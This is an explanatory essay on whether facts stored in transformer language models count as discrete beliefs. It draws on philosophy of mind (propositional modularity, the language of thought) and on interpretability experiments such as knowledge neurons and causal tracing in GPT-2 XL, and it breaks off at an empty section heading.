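# Are the facts stored in transformer language models discrete beliefs?

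## What is a factual association in a language model?

A factual association is a link in a language model that leads from a subject and a relation to an object. For example, a model that associates the Space Needle with its location will continue the words "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Language models are programs that predict how a text continues, and nearly all the large ones use a design called the transformer. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) traced completions like this one to particular components of a transformer, then rewrote single facts by slightly changing the model's numerical parameters. They and others sometimes describe the associations found and changed in such experiments as the model's beliefs. If that is right, a model's picture of the world consists at least partly of separate items that someone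 could look up and correct one at a time.

### From text to prediction

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or, often, parts of words. It then turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) that reflects only the token and its place in the text. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) treats each word as one token for simplicity, which gives the Space Needle prompt six tokens.

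The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. A hidden state is the vector at one token position after a given layer. GPT-2 XL, one of the models that Meng and colleagues studied, has 1.5 billion adjustable numbers and 48 layers, so the six-word prompt produces a grid of 288 hidden states. The model reads its prediction from just one of them, the last layer's state at the last word, "downtown", which it converts into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Information computed at "Needle" therefore affects the answer only if it is passed to "downtown".

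Each layer changes a hidden state by adding two things to it:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state at token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{(l)}$ is the contribution of attention, and $m_i^{(l)}$ is the contribution of the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), the feed-forward part of the layer.

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. A head computes a "query" vector at the current position and compares it with a "key" vector from each position so far. The better the match, the more of that position's "value" vector the head adds to the current state. The state at "Needle" can therefore include information about the word "Space" before it, and the state at "downtown" can include information the model has gathered at "Needle". In GPT-style models, a token never draws on the tokens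 after it, so the hidden states at "Needle" are the same whether the sentence goes on to mention the tower's city or its height. The model therefore adds any information about the Space Needle at that position before the relation appears.

The MLP layer works on each position separately. Its formula has two matrices. Without the labels for layer and position, it is:

$$x = \gamma(h + a), \qquad m = W_{proj}\,\sigma(W_{fc}\,x)$$

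Here $h$ is the hidden state from the previous layer, and $a$ is what attention has just added. The function $\gamma$ rescales their sum to a standard size. The matrix $W_{fc}$ turns the result into a longer vector, going from 1,600 numbers to 6,400 in GPT-2 XL. The function $\sigma$ lets large positive entries through and suppresses most of the rest. The matrix $W_{proj}$ then brings the vector back to its original length so that the model can add it to the hidden state. Each of the 6,400 entries in the longer vector is a unit, or neuron.

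*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) gives an idealized account of how this arithmetic could hold a fact, using the Golden Gate Bridge as an example. Interpretability researchers call a direction in the space of hidden states a "feature" if it tracks some entity or property. In the example, attention has brought features for "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together at one position. The first matrix combines them into strong activity in one unit, the filter removes weak and accidental activity elsewhere, and a single large number in the second matrix connects that unit to a feature for "in San Francisco". In the simplest form a factual association could take, one number in the second matrix would likewise connect a unit for the Space Needle to a feature for "in Seattle".

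Real models pack more features into a layer than the layer has units by letting the directions overlap, and one unit may take part in dozens or hundreds of features. The second matrix can still turn the bridge's direction into an output that points strongly towards San Francisco, but that output also points towards the opening date and the designer, and the same weights are used for other subjects too. A model can therefore hold a factual association without setting aside any part of itself for that association alone. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), a theoretical study of a one-layer transformer, defines storage in a way that doesn't require each fact to have its own weight. Under its definition, an MLP stores a fact of three members if, when it receives the sum of the vectors for two of them, its output matches the third better than it matches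 any other token.

The word "recall" is itself partly a choice of description. In *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, Beckmann (2026) points out that any multiplication of a vector by a matrix can be read either as detecting patterns in the input or as retrieving stored rows of numbers, and that the arithmetic is the same. Beckmann sketches a test that might separate the two readings, by checking whether one input feature carries most of the weight towards an output feature, but does not run it. Attention heads, like MLP layers, multiply by learned matrices and recall some facts that way. In a typical transformer, they have about half as many parameters as the MLP layers, which is one reason researchers have looked for stored facts mainly in the MLP layers.

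### Weights and activations

The numbers in the matrices are the model's weights, which are set during training. The model receives the opening of a passage and predicts the next token, and the training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. After training, the weights stay the same whatever text the model receives. Hidden states and the activity of units are activations, which the model computes for a particular text and which exist only for that text. While a model is writing a soup recipe, its activations presumably contain nothing about Seattle, but it still has all the weights that lead from the Space Needle to Seattle.

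Philosophers make a similar distinction between kinds of belief. A dispositional belief is one a person holds even when not using it. Most people, for example, still believe that Paris is the capital of France while they are asleep. An occurrent belief is active now. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, places a neural network's dispositional attitudes in its weights and its occurrent ones in its activations. Beckmann suggests the same mapping but leaves exploring it carefully to later work. The proposal is attractive, but it only identifies where dispositional beliefs would be if a model had any. A lasting disposition to answer "Seattle" also need not come from one separate item in the weights.

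The distinction also separates two kinds of experiment, and Meng and colleagues ran both. Restoring or damaging an activation shows something about how the model handled one prompt, while changing a weight alters what the model will do with every later prompt that uses it.

### Triples and prompts

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). The format comes from knowledge bases, which are databases that answer queries such as (Dante, born-in, X). In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) applied the format to language models. They wrote a template for each relation, such as "[S] was born in [O]", filled in the subject, and had the model rank about 21,000 candidate words for the missing object. They counted a model as knowing a fact if it could predict the object. One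 of their test sets covered 41 relations from Wikidata, a public knowledge base, with up to 1,000 facts for each. For GPT-style models, which only continue a text, experimenters use templates that end with the object and check whether the model's continuation matches it.

This kind of test can underestimate or overestimate how much a model has stored. Petroni and colleagues found that some templates drew out a fact better than others, and argued that their scores were therefore a lower bound on a model's knowledge. Scores can also be too high. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review, collects results on BERT, an early transformer that fills gaps anywhere in a sentence. BERT's accuracy dropped sharply when experimenters added negations or irrelevant statements to the prompts, and it could guess some answers from shallow cues in the wording.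 For example, a model that guesses birthplaces from the sound of surnames would be right about many people without having stored anything about them.

The triple is also the experimenter's notation. A model can produce completions that match it without containing three parts that correspond to the tower, the relation and the city.

### Why "belief", and why not

On their paper's project page, Meng and colleagues explain why they speak of knowledge by saying that "Knowing differs from saying". A model that knows a fact will apply it when the wording and context change, rather than just repeat a sentence it has picked up. They also write of editing "a model's belief in a specific fact". Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, preferred "belief" to "knowledge" because a model may contain a lot of knowledge for its readers without itself knowing anything.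 They used "belief" in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's bland sense, in which an animal's informational states count as beliefs if treating them that way lets us predict what the animal will do. They added that strict definitions would exclude much of what people sincerely hold. Their models, of about 100 million parameters, had belief-like qualities only to a limited extent, and gave consistent answers to paraphrases less than 70% of the time.

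In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) objects that knowing which word is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi lies south of Rwanda. On this view, a bare model encodes knowledge as an encyclopedia does, and nobody thinks an encyclopedia believes its entries. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) explains that the objection concerned the proper use of words, and that "belief" becomes more apt as systems gain ways to perceive, act and find things out. Herrmann and Levinstein think the original argument wrongly infers how a system works from what it is trained to do. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth, at least in some domains. This reply is sound, but it shows only that models might have beliefs.

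There is also disagreement over what the beliefs would be about. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that any implicit beliefs a model had would concern statistical correlations between tokens, not towers or cities. Chalmers tries to avoid part of the dispute by appealing to "generalized" attitudes, which do not require a mind and include even a thermostat's representation of the temperature.

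### Three claims to keep apart

Someone who reports that a model "stores the belief that the Space Needle is in Seattle" could be making any of these claims:

1. The model answers correctly: it completes the prompt with "Seattle".
2. The answer depends on an identifiable part of the model, such as certain MLP layers at the word "Needle".
3. That part is a belief that the Space Needle is in Seattle.

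A correct answer does not guarantee that an identifiable part of the model is responsible for it. The answer might be a guess based on a cue, or it might depend on small contributions from so many places that no part stands out. Even a part that the answer depends on may be nothing like a belief. The answer "Seattle" depends on the final hidden state at "downtown" because the model reads its prediction from there, but the same position in the grid determines what follows any six-word prompt. The MLP layers at "Needle" are a better candidate because they contribute while the model is processing the subject. Still, finding that the answer fails without them does not show what they represent, or whether the model uses the same state for anything besides that answer.

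A model's behavior can also provide evidence that it holds beliefs, even if no one has located a part of the model that stores them. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, playing the deduction game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They made 16 different requests about each case, some for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. From some of the responses they inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the responses correctly around 80 to 95% of the time, and Smolin and Wilder conclude that such models are "usefully described as holding beliefs".

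Their result is good evidence that a strong model's answers are coherent, although Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, found lines of conversation that led models to withdraw even basic commitments such as 2 + 2 = 4, with some newer models resisting longer. But the method doesn't examine the model's internals, and it tests judgements about a patient or a game described in the prompt, whereas the Space Needle's location would have to come from the weights. A model could pass even if its stored facts were thoroughly entangled. Propositional modularity, the philosophical thesis most often used to assess the localization experiments, further requires each belief to be a functionally separate state.

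## What would make a stored fact a discrete belief?

Propositional modularity is a thesis about what people ordinarily take beliefs to be. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, used it to argue that certain connectionist models, small neural networks that some psychologists were then proposing as accounts of human memory, cannot contain beliefs. They concluded that if human memory works like these networks, then beliefs do not exist, just as witches and phlogiston do not. They took no position on whether human memory does work this way. Their standard applies directly to a language model, so that question can stay open here.

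The standard has three parts. Beliefs are functionally discrete, they have a content, and they help to cause other beliefs and eventually behavior.

### Gaining, losing and using one belief

Beliefs are functionally discrete if a person can gain or lose one without the others changing. Ramsey and colleagues give the example of Henry, who wakes from a nap having completely forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, but having forgotten nothing else. This would be odd, but it makes sense. They allow that Henry needs other beliefs to have this one, since someone who had never heard of cars or refrigerators could not believe it, and that a new belief often brings others with it. When someone tells Henry where the keys are, he may conclude that they aren't in the ignition, though he may also fail to.

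Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, thinks that this still makes beliefs too independent. If Henry forgets that he has unplugged the phone, he also forgets that he unplugged something and that nobody can call him. We ordinarily count these as different beliefs, so Henry has lost a small cluster of them. Egan's correction seems right. If a language model's facts are discrete beliefs, then, removing one may also remove its closest consequences, but it should not disturb unrelated facts.

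Content matters because people explain a belief's effects by what the belief is about. Suppose someone believes that mountain snow always delays the train. If they hear that it has snowed in the mountains, they will normally expect a delay. Those two beliefs explain the expectation in anyone who has them, whatever else is true of their brain.

Another example involves reasoning. A butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs, so he infers that the butler is lying. He could have used either belief or both, and Ramsey and colleagues hold that there is normally a fact about which he used. Clouseau can hold both beliefs but draw the inference from only one of them.

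It is harder to say how anyone could find out which belief was responsible. The philosopher Andy Clark suggested that a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 would not have called without believing that there had been a crash, but would have called without believing that cats have fur. On this test, single beliefs could have their own effects even in a network that stored them all inseparably. Stich's reply to Clark, *Do True Believers Exist?*, uses the Clouseau case against the test. Suppose that Clouseau's belief about the train led him to his conclusion. Without it, the belief about the hotel might have come to mind instead, and he would have reached the same conclusion. The test would then wrongly imply that the belief about the train had no effect.

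Experiments on language models face the same difficulty. If an experimenter removes a stored item and the model still gives the same answer, it may have used that item before the removal and switched to another afterward.

### Networks A and B

Older models of memory fit propositional modularity easily. In a semantic network, each proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts involved. A programmer can delete one node and leave the rest alone, and can check whether a particular search activated the node for "Cats have paws".

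Ramsey and colleagues built a different kind of network for comparison. Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, and its task was to sort 16 simple propositions about animals into ten true ones and six false ones. Each proposition had a code of 16 digits, eight for the animal and eight for the property:

| Proposition | Animal | Property | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
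| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | 1 (true) |
| Dogs have paws | 11000011 | 00110011 | 1 (true) |
| Cats have fur | 11001100 | 00001111 | 1 (true) |
| Cats have paws | 11001100 | 00110011 | 1 (true) |
| Fish have legs | 11110000 | 00111100 | 0 (false) |
| Fish have eggs (Network B only) | 11110000 | 11001000 | 1 (true) |

In its usual form, a network of this kind computes:

$$h_j = f\Big(b_j + \sum_{i=1}^{16} w_{ji}\,x_i\Big), \qquad y = f\Big(c + \sum_{j=1}^{4} v_j\,h_j\Big)$$

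Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th digit of the code, $h_j$ is the activity of hidden unit $j$, and $y$ is the output. The numbers $w_{ji}$ and $v_j$ are connection weights, $b_j$ and $c$ are constants called biases, and $f$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Every unit is connected to every unit in the next tier, so the network has 68 weights and five biases. Training adjusted them until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one.

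The trained network stored the right answers, but Ramsey and colleagues found no part of it that represented any single proposition. Each answer depended on many weights and several hidden units, and each weight contributed to many answers. They concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of a particular proposition played a part in a given computation.

The code for "Dogs have fur" equals, digit by digit, the code for "Cats have fur" minus the code for "Cats have paws" plus the code for "Dogs have paws". Each hidden unit adds up weighted digits and a bias, so its total for "Dogs have fur" follows from its totals for the other three. No change to the hidden units' weights and biases could alter that total and leave the other three exactly as they were. It might still be possible to remove the proposition in a looser sense, because the other totals could shift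 slightly without pushing any answer across its threshold.

This sharing also helps the network to generalize. The training set included "Dogs have legs" but not "Cats have legs" or "Cats have scales". When Ramsey and colleagues tested the network on the two new sentences, it correctly accepted the first and rejected the second. Since a network can give right answers it was not trained on, counting its right answers does not measure how many items it stores separately.

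Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B in the same way on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, the addition would be one new node. Networks A and B differed in many weights throughout, and none of the differences corresponded systematically to the new proposition. These differences don't show that the new proposition lacks a separable basis, because networks that start from different random weights usually end up with widespread differences even after identical training. A more direct test would be to try to add or remove a single proposition in one trained network.

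They also concluded that the two networks have nothing in common that a connectionist theory could describe, even though both store the information that dogs have fur. The same would be true of countless others trained on slightly different lists. Common sense, however, treats everyone who believes that dogs have fur as alike in a way that supports psychological laws. Egan replies that sciences at different levels often divide things up differently. Geneticists can say that a gene causes sickle-cell anemia even if biochemists have no special interest in the complex chemical structure that makes up the gene.

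### Could the beliefs be there after all?

Several critics argued that Network A might contain discrete beliefs that Ramsey and colleagues had missed. One version of the objection is an analogy with a word processor. The computer may keep parts of a sentence at scattered memory addresses, so someone inspecting the memory would struggle to locate it. But someone who understood the system well enough could erase any particular sentence and leave the rest untouched. Perhaps networks also store propositions discretely, in a code that nobody has worked out.

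Ramsey and colleagues conceded that they had no argument to rule out a hidden code, and that discovering one would leave their own argument "seriously undermined". They replied only that critics needed to show that such a code was likely, since a bare possibility was no serious threat.

That was a reasonable answer in 1990, but it made their case depend on what later research might find. Editing a single fact in a language model comes close to the word-processor test. The experimenter forms a hypothesis about how the model stores facts, changes one association, and checks whether the others are unchanged. An edit replaces a fact instead of erasing it, but the logic is similar. The test is demanding, because someone who understood the storage scheme could remove *any* sentence. One successful edit would therefore be much weaker evidence than a method that worked across many kinds of fact without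 changing other facts.

In an early attempt to meet the challenge, Forster and Saidel (1994) presented a small network that they called a concrete counterexample in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*. Egan describes it as a very simple distributed network in which a single representation can be added or deleted. The counterexample works only if the same features of the network are both distributed and separately active. A network with some discrete features and some distributed ones would not refute the original argument.

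Egan also argues, more generally, that a state can be functionally discrete without being a discrete part of the mechanism. The sickle-cell gene has a distinct role in an organism's development, even if the chemical structures that realize it have no distinct role in biochemistry. If this is right, a discrete belief does not need its own location in the network. An experimenter could still be able to change a fact without changing others, even if that fact is spread over ten MLP layers. Thousands of facts could also depend on the same layer and be impossible to change separately, so tracing a fact to a layer does not show that it is discrete.

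Another objection is that beliefs are patterns of activity. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, which define a point in a four-dimensional space. Each proposition has its own point, so each might have its own discrete state. Ramsey and colleagues reply that beliefs last even when no one is thinking about them. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, although they have probably not thought about it today. A pattern of activity exists only while the network is processing the relevant input, and Network A can have only one at a time. A transformer's hidden states also exist only during processing.

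The last objection identifies beliefs with the network's dispositions to produce the patterns, rather than with the patterns themselves. A sugar cube is soluble even when there is no water nearby, and Network A is disposed to respond to "Dogs have fur" in a certain way even when it is idle. Ramsey and colleagues reply that such a disposition lasts, as a belief should, but is still not discrete. Clouseau's belief about the train can be active while his belief about the hotel is not. In Network A, the basis of one disposition is inseparable from the basis of the others, so nothing in the network would correspond to using one and leaving another idle. Philosophers who think that having a belief is simply having the right dispositions would reject the demand that beliefs be discrete in this way.

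Even if one accepts the demand, the reply does not automatically apply to language models. Everything Network A does passes through the same four hidden units, but an MLP layer in GPT-2 XL has 6,400. Two facts could therefore depend on largely different units or share many of them, and only experiments on the model can show which.

A model that fails the test of propositional modularity might still have beliefs of some kind. The philosopher William Lycan held that "belief" may refer to an inner state that carries information but has only a few of the properties common sense gives to beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues had objected that, by the same reasoning, phlogiston would exist after all and be oxygen. Stich later called this objection a mistake and came to doubt that the claim "there are no beliefs" has a definite truth value. Propositional modularity is therefore a better test for discrete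 beliefs than for beliefs in general.

### The language of thought

Propositional modularity doesn't require a belief to have parts, but a stronger view, the language of thought hypothesis, does. Jerry Fodor revived it in 1975, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* sets out its main commitments. On this view, to believe that whales are mammals is to stand in the right relation to a mental sentence with that meaning. Philosophers often describe this as having the sentence in one's "belief box", a placeholder for whatever role distinguishes a belief from a desire or a fear. The sentence is built from simpler representations, including one for whales and one for mammals, and its meaning depends on what they mean and how they are combined. In Fodor's version, these simpler representations are literally parts of the sentence.

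In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) introduce their contrast between symbolic systems and neural networks with two simple machines. The first writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears, it writes P. It can go from "A and B" to "A" because "A" is part of what is on the tape, and it can do the same with any other pair. The second is a network with one node labelled "A and B" and another labelled "A", in which activating the first node activates the second. The network makes the same inference, but no part of the first node means A. Only the node's label has parts, and changing the labels would not affect how the network runs.

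The second machine shows that a state can be discrete without being structured like a sentence. An engineer could check whether the "A and B" node was active on a given occasion, and could remove it while leaving the others in place. A language model might likewise have a separate state for the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, with no component for the tower, the relation or the city, even though researchers label that state with a triple made of those three parts.

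Someone could memorize the English for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" from a phrase book and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because each entry is learned separately. But any native speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this property systematicity. They argue that thought has it too, and that the best explanation is that related thoughts are made from the same parts in different arrangements.

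Spreading a representation over many units does not give it this kind of structure, because the units need not mean anything individually. Even individually meaningful features aren't enough. Suppose a system represents "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" with a set of features that mark John and Bill as agents, Mary and Sally as the people acted on, and loving and hating as the relations. It would represent "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" with the same set. Finding features for the Space Needle, for location and for Seattle inside a model would therefore not show whether anything joins them in the right way.

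Some philosophers have proposed that beliefs are structured more like maps than sentences. The parts of a map also combine to represent something, but apparently without subjects, predicates or words such as "not" and "or". A map stores many facts in the same marks. Moving the Space Needle on a map of Seattle changes its distance from every other building at once, so the map does not store each distance as a separate fact.

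Fodor required a stored mental sentence only for beliefs that play a causal part in thinking. Most people believe that there are no elephants on Jupiter, although few had a mental sentence to that effect before the question came up. Daniel Dennett gave a similar example from computing, in which a programmer said of a rival's chess program that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The description predicted the program's moves well, but the program contained no explicit rule to that effect. A language model's answers could likewise fit a belief that the model does not store as a separate item.

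### Conditions for a discrete belief

A factual association in a language model would count as a discrete belief if it met the first four of these conditions. The fifth is needed only for the stronger claim that the model stores something like sentences.

1. It is separable. An experimenter could add, remove or replace it without disturbing unrelated facts, although its closest consequences might change with it. It does not need a location of its own.
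2. It is lasting. The model has it even while processing a text about something else, which means that its basis must be in the weights.
3. It has a content. The state concerns the Space Needle's being in Seattle and has its effects because of that, so it should matter across different wordings and tasks. A state that only made the word "Seattle" more likely after one phrase would not qualify.
4. It is selectively active in inference. A model might conclude that the Space Needle is in Washington State from its being in Seattle, or might have stored the state as a separate fact. There should be an answer to which association it used on a given occasion, as there is for Clouseau's beliefs about the hotel and the train.
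5. It is structured like a sentence. The state has parts for the subject, relation and object, the model uses those same parts in other facts, and their arrangement determines what the whole represents.

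## How was the recall of facts traced to particular layers and neurons?

The search for stored facts began with a way of reading the formula for an MLP layer. The layer's output is a weighted sum with one term for each unit:

$$m = \sum_{i} \sigma(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input, $k_i$ is the $i$-th row of the first matrix, $W_{fc}$, and $v_i$ is the $i$-th column of the second, $W_{proj}$. The product $k_i \cdot x$ is large when the input points strongly in the direction of $k_i$. Each unit therefore resembles a memory entry. Its key determines which inputs activate it, and its value is the vector it adds to the hidden state. Attention heads also have keys and values, but these are computed anew for each text, whereas those of an MLP layer are fixed weights.

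### What the keys respond to

Earlier researchers had noticed this resemblance. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) studied what the memories contain. They randomly picked ten of the 4,096 units in each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each of these 160 units, they collected the 25 sentence openings from the training text that activated it most. Graduate students then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25, with one student judging each unit.

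The students found at least one pattern for every unit and 3.6 on average. Between 65 and 80% of the openings fitted some pattern. In layers 1 to 9 most patterns were superficial, such as the opening ending in the word "substitutes". From layer 10 upward they more often concerned meaning. One unit in layer 13 responded to openings that broke off inside a time range, like "between 3 pm and 7", and one in layer 16 responded to text about television shows. A unit in layer 10 came closest to one part of a factual triple, responding when a text described something as part of a group, such as an Indian delegation or a list of films. None of these example patterns was a fact about a particular person or place.

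Geva and colleagues then converted each value vector into a ranking of the vocabulary, using the same step that turns a model's final hidden state into a prediction. If a unit stores what comes after a pattern, its top-ranked word should be the word that followed the opening that activated the unit most. In layers 1 to 10 this almost never happened. In the upper layers the rate rose to 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but the top-ranked word still did not match for nearly all units. The lower layers may use a different code, in which case the conversion would not work there.

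A typical input also activated hundreds of units in a layer at once. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top word was not the top word of any single unit in it. When a unit's top word did match the layer's, it was usually a very common word such as "the" or "of". So a single unit may be enough to produce a very common word, but most outputs combined the contributions of multiple units. The experiment did not test factual recall, and its main contribution was to suggest where to look for stored facts. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still presents retrieval of knowledge as one interpretation of what an MLP layer does.

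### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the units behind particular facts. They used a version of BERT with 12 layers and 3,072 units in each, and gave it 27,738 facts covering 34 relations, with about nine phrasings per relation. In prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", they examined only the units at the position of the gap. They gave each unit a score by a method called integrated gradients:

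$$\mathrm{Attr}(w) = \bar{w} \int_{0}^{1} \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

$P$ is the probability of the right answer as a function of the unit's activity $w$, and $\bar{w}$ is the unit's actual activity for this prompt. The method raises the activity from zero to $\bar{w}$ in small steps (20 in this study), measures how steeply the probability is changing at each step, and adds up the results. Since the formula varies only one unit, the exact integral is $P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$, which is how much the probability of the right answer would fall if that unit alone were set to zero.

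A unit therefore gets a low score if other units can compensate when it stops. The score measures the effect on the answer of losing the unit, which may be smaller than the unit's normal contribution. Clark's test of which belief was responsible for an inference had the same problem with Clouseau's beliefs about the hotel and the train.

A unit might also score highly because it handles the grammar of one phrasing. To exclude such units, Dai and colleagues scored the units separately for each phrasing of a fact and kept those with at least a fifth of the highest score. They then discarded any that did not recur in most phrasings (initially 70%) and called the rest knowledge neurons.

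Each fact had 4.13 knowledge neurons on average. This figure partly reflects the method, because Dai and colleagues adjusted the required share of phrasings for each relation until the average lay between two and five. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, while two facts with different relations shared only 0.09. Some of the neurons for Ireland's capital are therefore probably also neurons for France's capital.

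Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activity raised it by 31.17%. These are relative changes, so zeroing the neurons would reduce a probability of 50% to about 35%. When Dai and colleagues instead silenced neurons chosen only for being highly active, the probability fell by only 1.47%. The method finds neurons that matter to the answer, but the answer kept about 70% of its probability on average without them, so it also depends on much else.

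Dai and colleagues also collected web texts to see what activates the neurons. For the fact about Dublin, texts that called the city the capital of Ireland activated them most. A text that called Dublin perhaps the most iconic destination in Ireland activated them much less. This suggests that the neurons are sensitive to the relation as well as to the two names. But they may not be specific to Ireland, since neurons for capitals in general would respond the same way. The control texts can't rule this out, because they were either random or mentioned only the subject, with random words blanked out instead of the answer. Texts about other countries' capitals would have been a better control.

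In a small trial, overwriting the values of about four neurons made the model give a chosen new answer 34.4% of the time. Dai and colleagues left open whether a model can use what these neurons store for reasoning or other tasks less direct than filling in a blank. A stored fact would have to be available for such tasks to count as a discrete belief.

### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues turned from single units to the whole grid of hidden states. Their method, causal tracing, processes the same prompt three times:

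1. In the clean run, the model receives "The Space Needle is in downtown" as usual. The experimenter saves every hidden state and notes the probability of "Seattle", $P[o]$.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for "Space" and "Needle" before the first layer. The noise is three times as large as the normal variation between token vectors. The model can no longer tell what the subject is, and the probability of "Seattle" drops to $P_*[o]$.
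3. In the restored run, the noise is still there, but at one position and one layer the experimenter replaces the hidden state with the one saved from the clean run. The later layers then compute as normal. The resulting probability is $P_{*,\,\text{clean}\,h}[o]$.

Two differences summarize the outcome:

$$\text{total effect} = P[o] - P_*[o], \qquad \text{indirect effect} = P_{*,\,\text{clean}\,h}[o] - P_*[o]$$

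The total effect is the damage done by the noise. The indirect effect of a hidden state is the part of that damage repaired by restoring that state alone. Repeating the third run for every state in the grid maps where the information needed for the answer can be found.

Meng and colleagues made such maps for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL already completed correctly. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and about 8.5% in the corrupted run, and they report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoration worked best in two regions. One was the last word of the prompt in the upper layers, which is unsurprising because the model's prediction is read from there. The other was the last token of the subject ("Needle", in the example) in the middle layers. Restoring a single state at this position in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, almost half the total effect,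 although every other state at the subject's tokens had come from noisy input.

They next restored only what the MLP layers had added to the hidden state, or only what attention had added. Restoring the contribution of one layer had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighboring layers at a time:

| What was restored | Where | Average indirect effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | Last subject token, layer 15 | 8.7 |
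| Ten MLP contributions | Last subject token, around layer 17 | 6.6 |
| Ten attention contributions | Last subject token | 1.6 |
| Ten attention contributions | Last word of the prompt, around layer 32 | 8.0 |

MLP layers matter about four times as much as attention at the subject tokens, but the evidence is for a stretch of ten layers, not any single layer.

A restored state might help only because it identifies the prompt's subject for later layers. To check what the MLP layers do with that information, Meng and colleagues restored a state at the last subject token while holding the MLP outputs at that position to their corrupted values. Restoring states in the lowest layers then no longer repaired the answer, while restoring states in higher layers kept most of its effect. Holding attention to its corrupted values did not produce this difference between layers. A natural reading is that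 the low-layer state identifies the Space Needle, the middle MLP layers use it to add something the answer requires, and the higher-layer states already contain that addition.

Meng and colleagues proposed that the addition consists of remembered properties of the subject, which attention later copies to the last token. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. If so, the layer that stores a fact would be an accident of training, and knowing the layer would do little to show whether the fact is a discrete belief.

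Dai and colleagues found most of their knowledge neurons in BERT's topmost layers, while Meng and colleagues found an important site in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL. These findings do not necessarily conflict, because the two studies used different kinds of model and Dai and colleagues looked only at the position of the answer. When Meng and colleagues applied integrated gradients to the whole grid in GPT-2 XL, the scores were scattered and did not single out the last subject token. The choice of method therefore affects which parts of a model appear responsible for a fact.

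### What an average shows about one fact

An average indirect effect of 8.7 points could come from 1,000 facts that each recover about that much at layer 15. It could equally come from a mixture, with some facts recovering almost completely there and others not at all. The individual traces point to a mixture. For each fact, Meng and colleagues found the run of ten MLP layers that helped most, wherever it was. These best runs brought the right answer back to 23.6% on average, close to the original 27.0%, while the run around layer 17 at the last subject token brought it back to only 15.0%. Some of this gap is a statistical artifact, because the highest of many noisy measurements will always exceed a typical one. But some individual facts plainly don't follow the average:

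- When the model names the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive processing happens at "Windows" and not at "Player".
- For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, "Mitsubishi" matters and "Electric" does not.
- For the place where Madame de Montesson died, the decisive word is "Madame".
- For one musician's instrument, no run of MLP layers within the name was decisive. The model seemed to guess the piano from the word "performing" in the prompt.

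In the first two cases, the model may still be recalling the fact, but at an earlier token. In the last two, it may not be recalling a fact about the person. It could guess a place of death in France from a French title, or guess the piano because many performers play it. Meng and colleagues drew their sample at random from prompts that the model completed correctly, so it could include such lucky guesses. The average is good evidence that the middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject often matter in GPT-2 XL, but finding out whether they matter for the fact about the Space Needle requires tracing that fact.

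Causal tracing can show that the answer depends on information about the subject at "Needle", but even a perfect trace would not show that the model holds the tower's location as a separate item. The hidden state at "Needle" does not depend on the relation, which comes later in the prompt, so restoring that state restores whatever information it contains about the tower, not just the location.

### From the subject to the answer

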